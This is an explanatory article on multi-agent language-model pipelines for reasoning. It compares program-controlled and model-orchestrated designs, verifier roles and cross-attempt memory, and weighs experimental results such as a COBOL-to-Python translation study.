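# Multi-agent language-model pipelines for reasoning: program control, separate roles, and memory across attempts

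## What is a multi-agent reasoning pipeline, and what are the alternatives?

A multi-agent reasoning pipeline is a program that works on a hard problem by calling language models several times and giving them different jobs. For example, one call might write a mathematical proof and another might check it for mistakes. If the proof fails, the program starts a new attempt and can include a record of what went wrong before. Simpler ways to improve on a language model's first answer include asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer, having the model revise its own work, having several copies of it debate, and putting one model in charge of others.

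### Calls, tokens and contexts

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. In a model call, a program sends the model text, called a prompt, and gets text back.

The context is everything the model can draw on during that call: its instructions, the problem, any earlier exchanges the caller includes, and the answer so far. Its maximum size, the context window, is a million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million characters, for several Claude models. A large window is not a reason to include everything, because accuracy and recall decline as the context fills, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*. Engineers call this effect "context rot".

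A language model retains nothing between calls by default. To continue a conversation through Anthropic's API, a program has to send the full history with each request, so a chat that looks continuous to its user is a series of separate calls with longer and longer prompts. If a later call needs information from an earlier one, the program has to store it outside the model and put it into the new prompt.

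The same prompt often gives different answers on different calls, mainly because of sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should make answers repeatable, but they still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this to rounding combined with changes in batch size. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of its additions. The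 resulting small numerical differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks, and the rest of the answer is then generated from different text.

Operators who control their own servers can remove this variation, but users of a commercial service mostly cannot. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a set-up that gives identical outputs, even above temperature zero if the caller fixes the random seed, but runs about 34 percent slower on average. Where the variation remains, a pipeline's second attempt at a failed proof may succeed with the same prompt, and one successful run is weak evidence of how often the system works.

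### What makes a called model an agent

Companies and research groups define "agent" differently. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists an agent's three components as a model, tools it can use, and instructions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, define an agent as a model configured within a control loop, an interface, a representation of state and a set of permissions. They call the software around the model, which builds the prompts, manages memory and handles retries, the "harness". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" more narrowly, for a system in which the model directs its own process and choice of tools, and calls a system that follows predefined code paths a "workflow".

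Research on pipelines mostly needs the broad sense of "agent", which is a language model that receives its own instructions and context, and sometimes tools, to do one job. By this definition, a verifier that reads a single proof and returns a verdict is an agent, although Anthropic would call the whole arrangement a workflow. Two agents may well use the same model but receive different context. The verifier receives the prover's abandoned ideas only if the program passes them on.

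An agent with tools also runs its own loop, which Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) formalise in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *x*ₜ and retrieves relevant information from its memory *m*ₜ. It uses these to reason and plan, chooses an action *u*ₜ, and gets a result *o*ₜ from the tool. It then adds the triple (*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *o*ₜ) to its memory, giving *m*ₜ₊₁. So a prover with access to a calculator or a proof checker may make dozens of model calls before it returns anything to the program that started it.

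### A running example

The program below tries to prove a theorem. It allows at most R attempts and a budget of B tokens.

```
notes = []
spent = 0
for attempt in 1 .. R:
    if spent >= B: break
    proof  = call(PROVER, problem, notes)
    review = call(VERIFIER, problem, proof)
    spent  = spent + tokens used by both calls
    if review.verdict == "accept": return proof
    notes.append(review.objection)
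return "no accepted proof"
```

Suppose the first proof divides by a quantity that could be zero. The verifier rejects the proof and identifies the faulty step, and the program adds that objection to its list. The program then calls the prover again with a fresh context containing only the theorem and one sentence about division by zero. A designer could also include the failed proof, but this would make the prompt longer. The program checks the budget only between attempts, so a run can exceed B by up to the amount one attempt uses.

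This pipeline has three parts that a designer can change independently. The first is program control, in which an ordinary program, called the controller, decides which agent runs next, what input it gets, and when to stop. The control flow is the order of steps the controller imposes, including loops, branches, retries and stopping rules. An attempt is one complete try at the problem, and a run may contain many. Designers usually leave control to a program because it is predictable. For example, the prover cannot skip the verifier or start an eleventh attempt when R is ten.

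The second part is separate roles. An agent's role consists of its instructions, what it may see and do, and which model it uses. In the example, the prover sees the notes but the verifier does not, so earlier objections cannot influence the verifier's reading of a new proof. A verifier can also be an ordinary program instead of a model, such as a proof checker when the proof is in a formal language. The gate is the rule that turns verdicts into acceptance or rejection. In the example, a single "accept" is enough, but a stricter gate might require three verifiers to accept.

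The list of notes is the third part, cross-attempt memory, which is information that the program stores outside any model's context when an attempt ends and gives to later attempts. Because this program writes a note only after a failure, its list is also a negative memory, a record of what did not work. Without the notes, the program still runs, but each attempt starts from nothing and the verifier only filters independent attempts.

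### The alternatives

In a single pass, the program sends the problem to a model once and takes its answer, without a retry or a check by another call. The model can still reason at length within that call, because developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Qi and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which learned through such training to check its own steps and backtrack.

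Self-consistency asks a model the same question many times and returns the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. A program samples *m* replies to one prompt, at a temperature above zero so that the reasoning varies, then extracts the final answer from each reply and picks the one with the most votes. The calls are independent, so they can run at the same time. The correct answer can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30 percent of the time, where the right answer still wins if the wrong ones are scattered. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, taking more samples makes that answer more certain to win. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers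 or multiple-choice letters. Two correct proofs of a theorem rarely match, so the method does not carry over directly to proofs, though Wang and colleagues suggest that a good measure of agreement between texts could extend it.

Self-refinement has one model criticise and revise its own answer over several rounds. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts. The first produces a draft. The second asks the same model for feedback, with examples that steer it towards specific, usable suggestions. The third asks for a revision and includes all the earlier drafts and the feedback on each. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments, or when the feedback contains a stop signal, and the last draft is the output. A small program runs this loop too, so self-refinement is close to a pipeline. However, the same model writes and judges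 the answer, with no independent check before the answer is returned, and the revision prompt accumulates every draft, whereas the running example keeps one short note per failure.

In debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses copies of one model with identical instructions. Each copy first answers alone. The program then adds the other copies' answers to each one's context and asks for an updated response, and it can repeat this for any number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds. Every agent has to process every other agent's answer in each round, so the computation grows quickly as agents are added. The agents usually converged, though nothing guarantees that they will, and prompts that made them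 hold more stubbornly to their own solutions prolonged the debate. The method relies on agreement among the agents instead of a verifier.

In the last alternative, a model orchestrator replaces the program as controller and decides step by step which agent runs next, with what input, and when to stop. In the orchestrator-workers pattern that Anthropic describes, a central model breaks the task into subtasks that are not specified in advance, delegates them to worker models and combines their results. In the running example, the orchestrator would replace the `for` loop. It might assign two provers different lemmas, ask for a verdict on one of them, drop the other, and declare the theorem proved or give up. An ordinary program usually still sets some outer limit, such as a maximum number of iterations. Anthropic counts orchestrator-workers as a workflow because the sequence of splitting, delegating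 and combining stays fixed, and uses the word "agent" only when the model controls the whole process.

### History, 2022 to 2024

The inner loop of a tool-using agent goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between written thoughts, actions such as a Wikipedia search, and observations. A thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it is added to the context and so influences the next action. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) put an outer loop around agents of this kind and is the closest ancestor of the running example. An actor tries the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a third component writes a short reflection on what to do differently, which the actor receives on its next trial. *Reflexion* usually kept only one to three reflections because contexts were short at the time. On question-answering tasks,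 its evaluator compared the answer with the known correct one, which is impossible when the correct answer is unknown.

Self-Refine and Reflexion both appeared in March 2023, and debate followed in May. Teams of agents modeled on the staff of a software company appeared that summer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, divided the work into design, coding and testing. Within each subtask, an instructor agent and an assistant agent talked until they agreed on a solution, and only that solution, not the conversation, passed to the next phase. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, arranged five roles in a fixed sequence, from product manager to quality-assurance engineer. They worried that free conversation would distort information as it passed between agents, so their agents exchanged structured documents. The engineer agent also ran its own code against tests, with at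 most three retries. Reviewers such as Chowa, Alvi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Action*, present role-based teams as a response to the limits of single agents like ReAct and Reflexion.

Later work has tested some of these designs and incorporated others. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) finds that ReAct's success on planning tasks came from the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. Anthropic still described an agent in December 2024 as essentially a model that uses tools in a loop. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) wraps Reflexion's outer loop around a ReAct agent, with a memory that holds three reflections and drops the oldest first. Models trained to check themselves now do, in a single call, part of what Self-Refine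 did with separate prompts. Zhu and Cai's review raises the question of whether some of the reported gains of multi-agent teams may have come from extra computation and not from the way the agents were organised. Answering it takes an equal-budget comparison, in which the competing systems may spend the same amount of tokens, calls or money.

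## Who decides the next step, the program or the model?

In the running example, a `for` loop and an `if` statement determine what happens after each call, whereas a model orchestrator does so by generating text. The difference affects how runs fail and how much text each call has to process. Many systems combine the two methods.

### How a controller works

The running example leaves out several things that a long run needs. Here is a fuller version.

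```
state = load_saved() or {attempts: 0, notes: [], spent: 0}
while state.attempts < R and state.spent < B and now() < DEADLINE:
    proof  = call(PROVER, problem, state.notes)
    review = call(VERIFIER, problem, proof, returns=REVIEW, tries=5)
    state.attempts = state.attempts + 1
    state.spent    = state.spent + tokens used by both calls
    if review.verdict == "accept": return proof
    state.notes.append(review.objection)
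    save(state)
return "no accepted proof"
```

The program stores the attempt count, the token count and the notes in variables, which are exact and take up no context. A model that tracks its own progress has to work out from the conversation which attempt it is on, and it can miscount.

A branch test reads the variables and selects the next step. Some tests use facts that the program can establish. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a troubleshooting workflow in which the program measures how full a Java server's long-lived memory is, then takes one path above 90 percent and another below. The paper also compares two ways to stop a travel planner from repeating a restaurant. An instruction in the prompt may fail, but code that checks each choice against the earlier ones catches every repeat. Other tests, such as the one on the verifier's verdict here,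 rely on a model's judgement.

A program can branch on a model's reply only if the reply has a predictable form. `REVIEW` stands for a typed return value, here a verdict that must be "accept" or "reject", plus an objection as text. If the reply doesn't fit, the program calls the verifier again, up to five times in all. These repeat calls have their own limit so that a formatting problem doesn't use up attempts at the theorem. The verifier can still return a correctly formatted "accept" for a false proof.

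The `while` condition enforces the limits on attempts, tokens and time. The last line of the loop saves a checkpoint, a copy of the state that survives a crash. The same prompt can give a different answer when repeated, so a controller cannot rebuild a lost run by repeating its calls and has to store what they returned. The version above would lose a finished proof if the machine failed during verification. Saving after every call would avoid this.

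A checkpoint helps only with some failures. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also point out that a restored agent can repeat actions that already took effect outside the program, such as payments. Proof search has few such actions, so it is an easy case for checkpoints.

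Finally, each `call` starts with a fresh context, so if the designer forgets to pass a definition, the prover has to do without it.

### The argument from compounding errors

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model should never decide which step runs next. Looping, branching and ordering steps have one correct execution, which programming languages already carry out perfectly. Models are suited to work with no single correct output, such as summarising a text or judging an argument. A model orchestrator chooses each step by sampling, so any choice may be wrong. In their example, the task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A three-line loop handles the order of steps, whereas a model in charge may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth, or stop early.

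If a model makes each control decision correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never repaired, then a run of *N* decisions has no errors with probability *p*ᴺ. At *p* = 0.99, this is 0.90 for ten decisions and about 0.37 for a hundred. With a better model, at *p* = 0.999, it is 0.90 for a hundred decisions but about 0.37 for a thousand. This is why Qi, Zhang and colleagues don't expect stronger models to remove the problem. In their view, better prompts and smarter retries lower the error rate per step, but only moving the loop into code guarantees that it runs *n* times.

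Both assumptions behind the sum are false for real agents, which often notice and fix their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues annotated 1,403 errors by agents that operate computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. They recovered from 54.8 percent of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8 percent on web tasks. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9 percent and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6 percent. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a weaker model, the small open Qwen3-8B, recovered from only 18.74 percent of its wrong steps.

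If a model repairs a share *r* of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). At *p* = 0.99, a repair rate of 54.8 percent raises the chance of a hundred-step run with no lasting errors from 0.37 to 0.64, and a rate of 18.74 percent raises it to 0.44. These figures are only an illustration, because the two studies counted errors of all kinds, not just wrong control decisions. With repair, the chance still falls as runs get longer, but more slowly.

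Errors also aren't independent. They cluster because some problems are much harder than others and because one mistake makes the next more likely. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits succeeded 90.5 percent of the time in general but 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs without errors. If half the problems have *p* = 0.999 and the other half *p* = 0.981, the average is still 0.99, but 53 percent of hundred-step runs are clean instead of 37 percent. When a run does go wrong, however, clustered errors are harder to recover from. Of the 95 failed runs, 72 percent contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. That sample excludes runs that recovered and succeeded, so these figures describe how repair fails but not how often it does.

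Most tasks also don't need an error-free run. Fetching a page twice, for example, wastes tokens but may not harm the report. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of runs where they recovered from every error, and in 20.6 percent of runs where they recovered from none.

So the sum gives a poor estimate of how often a particular agent will succeed. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that a loop written in code completely removes one source of error and that the benefit grows with the number of decisions the loop replaces.

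A program that branches on a model's verdict gets much less of this benefit. Suppose the verifier in the running example wrongly accepts 5 percent of false proofs, and the theorem is too hard for the prover. Each attempt then gives a false proof another chance to pass. After ten attempts, the probability that the program has returned one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, even though the `while` loop has run correctly. Raising *R* increases this probability. A designer can lower the error of each judgement, for example by voting on every step as *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does, but the verdict still comes from a model.

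Qi, Zhang and colleagues themselves allow a function to ask a model which stage should come next and then follow the answer. The program can guarantee that the answer is one of the permitted stages and that the loop ends, but not that the model picked the right stage.

Their main evidence is an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, tested on three groups of tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 15 steps, it solved 93.5 percent of the browser tasks, 80.0 percent of those that span several applications and 100 percent of the operating-system tasks. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists 78.5, 60.2 and 91.7 percent for the same model with up to 100 steps. But the two systems were built separately, and a step in one may do more than a step in the other, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from moving the loop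 into code.

They do not contest that fully exploratory tasks with no known structure, such as brainstorming or research without set stages, may benefit from a model orchestrator. Mathematical proof is only partly exploratory. The outer steps (prove, check, try again) are known in advance and easy to write as a loop, but which lemma to try and when to abandon an approach are not known in advance.

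### How much each call has to read

A model acting as orchestrator chooses the next step by reading what has happened so far, so in the basic design its context grows with every step. In *OrchMAS* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), for example, a trained orchestrator writes a request to another model, and the program appends the request and the reply to the history that the orchestrator reads on its next turn.

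If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole history at every call, it reads 198,000 tokens of history on the hundredth call and 9.9 million over all hundred calls. Many services charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't shorten the context. Accuracy declines well before the history fills the window, and once the history outgrows it, the system has to cut or summarise the history and may lose a constraint from twenty steps earlier.

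When a program controls the steps, Qi, Zhang and colleagues organise the context like the memory of nested function calls. A running call sees the full context of the calls that contain it, and a finished call leaves only a summary for its caller. Suppose the main program calls a function that proves a lemma, and this function calls a prover and then a verifier. While the prover works, its context holds the main problem, the lemma and its own task. When it returns, the program removes its abandoned ideas from the live context and keeps a summary. The context depends on how deeply the calls are nested, not on how many steps have run.

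The summaries stay with the parent call, so its context still grows with the number of steps unless the program also caps the list. In the running example, the list of notes grows by one objection per attempt. With summaries of 50 tokens, the hundredth call reads about 5,000 tokens of history instead of 198,000. Summarising also loses information, a fault that Qi, Zhang and colleagues find in orchestrators that shorten their history. They reply that the program keeps the complete record for replay and debugging, but that helps the engineer more than the next agent, which sees only the summary.

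### Designs between the two extremes

In ATLAS, a system that translates old business software into Python, the program decides every next step (Lwin and Kumar, 2026, *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*). The model only writes code, which a fixed sequence of stages applies, checks and tests. The program branches only on its configuration and on things it can observe, such as whether any files changed. When there are several ways to apply an edit, it tries them in a set order until one works. Lwin and Kumar state that identical inputs therefore produce identical sequences of tool calls. This also requires the model's output to have the same observable effects each time, because whether a file changed depends on what the model wrote. In Lwin and Kumar's tests, ATLAS was about as accurate as a version in which the model controlled the tools, and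 it used fewer tokens.

In QED, a system for proving open mathematical problems by An, Ye and colleagues (2026), a model reads the reports on a failed proof and returns one of three labels. Based on the label, the program asks for a new proof of the same plan, a revised plan, or an entirely new plan. Each level has its own limit, so with the example settings of three proofs per plan, two plans per approach and three approaches, a run stops after at most 18 proofs. The program wastes some attempts if the model misdiagnoses a failure, but it returns a wrong result if the model accepts a false proof.

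**A state machine with learned transitions.** A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by a transition rule. *MATA* (Cai, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trained language model, with 4 billion parameters, in place of that rule. It answers questions about images using three agents: one for quick perception, one that writes a single program to solve the question, and one that works step by step. After each agent finishes, the model reads the shared record of results and chooses the next state, which is either an agent or "final". Inside each agent, hand-written rules decide the steps. The program ends the run after 15 steps, and if an agent fails, it temporarily removes that agent from the list of states so that the model can't keep choosing it.

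To train the model, Cai and colleagues ran the system on sample questions and followed nearly every possible sequence of agents to a fixed depth. They scored the final answers and worked backwards, labelling each decision with the choice that led to the best score, which gave 90,854 examples. This search limits the method because the number of sequences grows rapidly as designers add agents.

On GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, the system scored 57.1 percent with random transitions, 58.5 percent when an untrained model chose them and 64.9 percent when a trained model did. The perception agent alone scored 61.5 percent, so the three agents together beat it only when the controller was trained, by 3.4 points. Training added less on most of the other benchmarks, for example 1.4 points on OK-VQA, where questions need outside knowledge.

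**The model writes a script once.** In late May 2026 Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Code, its coding agent. For a large task, the model writes a JavaScript script that coordinates other agents, and a separate runtime executes it. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the script, not the model, decides what runs next. The function `agent()` starts one agent, `pipeline()` starts one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` runs several at once and waits for them all. In the documentation's example, one agent lists the files in a folder in a required format, and the script then starts an agent for each file to look for missing login checks. The results stay in the script's variables, and the model that wrote the script receives only the final answer.

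The runtime allows at most 16 agents at a time by default, 4,096 items in a single call and 1,000 agents in a run. If an agent's reply doesn't match the required format after five tries, the call fails. An agent that stops producing output restarts from the same prompt, at most five times. The script may not read the clock or generate random numbers, because a relaunched script has to make the same calls as before. When a user relaunches a stopped run, the runtime reuses saved results up to the first agent that failed or whose prompt has changed, then reruns that agent and every later one. If a script started agents A, B, C and D and B failed, the runtime reuses A's result and reruns the other three, even if C and D had finished.

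Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons to move the plan out of the conversation and into a script. The model may stop early in a long context, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when judging them. It also drifts from the original goal as repeated summaries drop details. A script that loops over the 50 items starts 50 agents, each with its own context. The article also says that workflows often use more tokens and that most ordinary coding tasks don't need them.

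The best-known use is a rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that the rewrite produced about 750,000 lines in eleven days, with 99.8 percent of the existing tests passing. Two agents reviewed each file, and a loop then repaired the code until the build and the tests ran cleanly. Because Bun already had a large test suite, the script could use test results instead of a model's judgment to decide when to stop. Few proof problems have a comparable check unless the proof is written in a formal language.

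*LLM-as-Code* objects that a model-generated plan is still a sampled product, and that the program will faithfully carry out a bad one. This is correct, but the risk is different from that of a model orchestrator, which can go wrong at any of a thousand steps, with the user seeing the mistake only afterwards. A script can contain a mistake that affects every item, but a person can read it before it runs and reuse it if it works. Even a good script doesn't guarantee that every file gets checked. In the file-audit example, the first agent may overlook a file. If a later agent fails permanently, the script's last line drops its empty result from the list, and nothing in the returned answer shows that one file went unchecked.

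Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath Agent Team*, built an orchestrator for mathematical research, the kind of open-ended work for which Qi, Zhang and colleagues make their exception. The orchestrator is a model that chooses each step as results arrive. They rejected fixed pipelines because research rarely proceeds in a fixed order and errors pass from each stage to the next. If a subtask fails, the orchestrator can start a fresh copy of it, return to the planning stage, or open a new branch under different conditions. It can also send independent lemmas to several agents at once.

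However, a graph outside the model records which subtasks depend on which, and a ledger records each task's owner and status, so the orchestrator doesn't rely on its own context to remember them. Only the orchestrator may change the ledger, and software checks that the changes follow fixed rules. Agents pass files to one another through the orchestrator, which keeps its context short by forwarding them unread. This addresses the complaint about context growth without giving control to a program. Qi, Zhang and colleagues doubt that adding such records to an orchestrator is enough, since a model still decides what to write in them. Fixed rules can block an incomplete or inconsistent entry, but they can't stop the orchestrator from pursuing a lemma it shouldn't.

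Over two months the system solved 11 problems, including open questions in algebra and computational complexity. Mathematicians could step in while it worked. The results show that a model orchestrator can support serious research, but case studies like these can't show whether a fixed pipeline with the same models would have solved the same problems.

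## What happens when only the controller is changed?

Measuring what control contributes requires keeping the models, prompts, tools and tasks the same and changing only the controller. Lwin and Kumar did this with ATLAS, their system for translating COBOL, an old business language still used in finance and government, into Python. ATLAS has a single agent, so their experiment isolates the effect of control and doesn't measure the effect of separate roles.

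### The COBOL experiment

In both versions the model writes the Python code. In the fixed version, ATLAS's usual sequence of stages handles everything else. In the other version, the model also decides which tool to use next, how to repair a failure and when to stop. Both versions have the same tools for reading, writing and listing files, fetching web pages, running shell commands and using version control.

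The tasks come from the NIST COBOL85 suite, 382 programs that average about 1,200 lines and test whether a COBOL system follows the language standard. Each program has tests with known outcomes, so no model has to judge the translations.

Lwin and Kumar translated each program several times with different random seeds and computed four measures:

- Mean accuracy is the share of a program's tests on which the Python output matches the reference, averaged over programs and runs.
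- Success rate is the share of runs in which the translation runs without errors and passes every test.
- The 5th percentile is the accuracy that only the worst 5 percent of a program's runs fall below.
- The worst-tenth average is the mean accuracy of the worst 10 percent of runs.

| Model | Controller | Mean accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
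| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | program | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| | model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | program | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| | model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | program | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| | model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

Mean accuracy was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points higher with program control than with the model orchestrator, and the two worst-case measures were 0.3 to 1.0 points higher. But the model orchestrator had the higher success rate with all three models, by 1.6, 2.7 and 3.4 points. The paper's abstract reports the accuracy and worst-case results but leaves out the success rates.

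The largest difference was in token use. On complex groups of programs, such as those for arithmetic and sequential files, the model orchestrator often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while the program orchestrator used roughly 400,000 to 700,000. Lwin and Kumar report that program control reduced token use by up to a factor of 3.5.

### How program control can be more accurate and succeed less often

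Accuracy, unlike success rate, gives partial credit, so comparing the two shows how bad the failures were. A successful run passes every test and has an accuracy of 1. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 under program control, 90.2 percent of runs succeeded, contributing 90.2 points to the average accuracy of 96.6. The other 6.4 points came from the 9.8 percent of runs that failed, which must have passed about 65 percent of their tests. Under the model orchestrator, 8.2 percent of runs failed, and they passed about 56 percent of their tests. The same calculation gives 66 percent under program control and 43 percent under the model orchestrator for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 70 and 55 percent for Grok. So the model orchestrator failed less often, but its failed runs passed a smaller share of their tests.

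A likely reason is that a model free to try another repair can fix a translation that the fixed sequence would submit with a few tests failing, but can also make the code worse. This is a guess, because Lwin and Kumar don't trace individual runs.

Which measure matters depends on the use. If a programmer will finish the translation by hand, one that passes most tests is more useful than one that fails most of them. But a proof with one false step has failed, so success rate is the closer analogue for proofs, and the model orchestrator has the higher success rate.

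The model orchestrator also spent more tokens, so this was not an equal-budget comparison. With the same budget, a fixed program could translate each file two or three times and keep a version that passes. Two tries would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 90.2 to 99.0 percent if failures were independent, but they probably aren't. The 5th percentile is less than a point below the mean, and it would be far below if every program failed now and then. Most failures must therefore come from the same programs repeatedly, so retries would help much less than this estimate implies.

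The evidence that program control is more stable is also thin. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the worst-tenth average accuracy is 1.3 points below the mean under both controllers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap is 1.3 points under program control and 1.5 under model control. The difference is noticeable only with Grok, where the gaps are 1.8 and 2.4 points. The paper doesn't report the number of repeat runs or confidence intervals. It also compares one final translation per program, and the program-controlled version passed 9,006 of 9,346 checks while the model-controlled version passed 8,986. The table's figures for groups of programs do not add up to these totals, so a gap of 20 checks deserves little weight. The experiment does establish that, on this task, program control cost much less for about the same quality.

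### Other tests with matched conditions

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) rewrites the control logic of existing agents as text and compares three ways of running it: the original code, a model given the text as ordinary instructions, and a model-based runtime that executes the text. On OSWorld, the benchmark of computer tasks, the code scored 47.1 and the text run by the runtime scored 46.3. The text versions often used more model calls, tool calls or tokens. This fits the COBOL result of similar quality with higher resource use.

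Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOrch*, found a clear advantage for having the model choose each step. They tested 650 office procedures that use services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce, each with several sets of input data. In one condition, the model writes a complete workflow before it sees any data, and a program runs it with no further model calls. In the other, the model picks one tool call at a time and sees each result before picking the next. The score depends on both how closely the tool calls match a reference run and whether the run made the right changes and no others.

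Step-by-step control scored higher with every model. The gap was 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5, the last two with extended reasoning. Liu, Huang and colleagues compared usage for three models and found that step-by-step control took 23.2 times as many model calls and 3.6 times as many output tokens.

But this experiment changes more than who holds control, because the step-by-step model sees intermediate results and the model that writes a workflow in advance doesn't. Showing the workflow-writing model the input data made almost no difference on average over six models, so the input alone doesn't explain the gap. Many workflows were also broken. With the small model Qwen3-4B, 62 percent of runs produced nothing that could be scored, compared with 6 percent for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning. Most of the workflows that models later repaired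 had faults that a checker could have found before running anything, such as a wrong argument type or a bad reference to an earlier step. Part of the gap therefore reflects how well a model writes programs. A pipeline that people write and debug avoids that problem, and it can call a model in the middle of a run, which these workflows could not do.

Long coding tasks are a harder test, because the next useful step depends on what has gone wrong so far. *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave one coding agent 80 such tasks, three times each, and varied what happened whenever it paused. The agent succeeded in 27.5 percent of runs with no controller, at an estimated $2.61 per run. It succeeded in 31.25 percent, at $9.47, when a fixed program repeated the original goal and told it to continue. When a second model read a progress report and chose the next assignment, the agent succeeded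 in 24.2 to 36.25 percent, depending on the model, at $11.58 to $34.68.

Four of the six controller models beat the fixed program and two did worse. The best, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 87 of 240 runs, against 75 for the program. That difference could easily be chance, and GPT-5.5 cost more than three times as much. The program was about as simple as a controller can be, with no tests and no branching, so these results are little evidence of how a program with those features would compare.

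*Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of control, all with the same model and search tool, on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. F1 measures the overlap between the words of the given answer and the correct one. ReAct, in which the model decides when to search and when to stop, had the highest F1, at 0.266. Three fixed workflows scored 0.163 (one search), 0.170 (two searches) and 0.063 (a search and a check), and the last used almost twice as many tokens as ReAct.

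Their own method lies between the two. At each step, a program scores five possible actions (respond, retrieve, call a tool, verify or stop) and takes the highest:

utility = gain − λ₁ · step cost − λ₂ · uncertainty − λ₃ · redundancy

The model estimates the gain and the uncertainty, and the weights λ set how much each penalty counts. The formula makes a run easier to inspect, since an engineer can see which term led to an extra search. On these questions, though, the method was less accurate than letting the model decide, as ReAct does. It reached an F1 of 0.236 and used 1,294 tokens per question against ReAct's 547. The paper's headline saving of 10.6 percent is relative to another version of the same method, not to ReAct.

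### Larger gains from looser comparisons

The most striking figures in favour of program control come from experiments that changed more than the controller. For example, Qi, Zhang and colleagues compared their agent with separately built systems on OSWorld. Their agent solved 86.8 percent of tasks overall in at most 15 steps, against 80.4 percent for the best leaderboard entry they list and 72.1 percent for the entry that also uses Claude Sonnet 4.6.

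The 86.8 percent and the leaderboard's overall scores also cover different tasks. The 86.8 percent comes from three groups of tasks. The leaderboard's overall scores must include others, because Kimi K2.6 scores below Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all three groups but higher overall.

Qiu and colleagues tested their hand-written workflows on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip planning under many constraints. With Claude Sonnet 4, their system produced a fully valid plan for 35.56 percent of requests, compared with 10.40 percent for ReAct and 18.00 percent for a multi-agent travel planner from Google. Google's system is called ATLAS but is unrelated to the COBOL system of the same name. Qiu and colleagues report using 1,000 test requests and averaging over three seeds, but 3,000 runs cannot give 35.56 percent. That figure matches 64 out of 180, and the benchmark's validation set has 180 requests, so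 the systems may have been tested on different requests.

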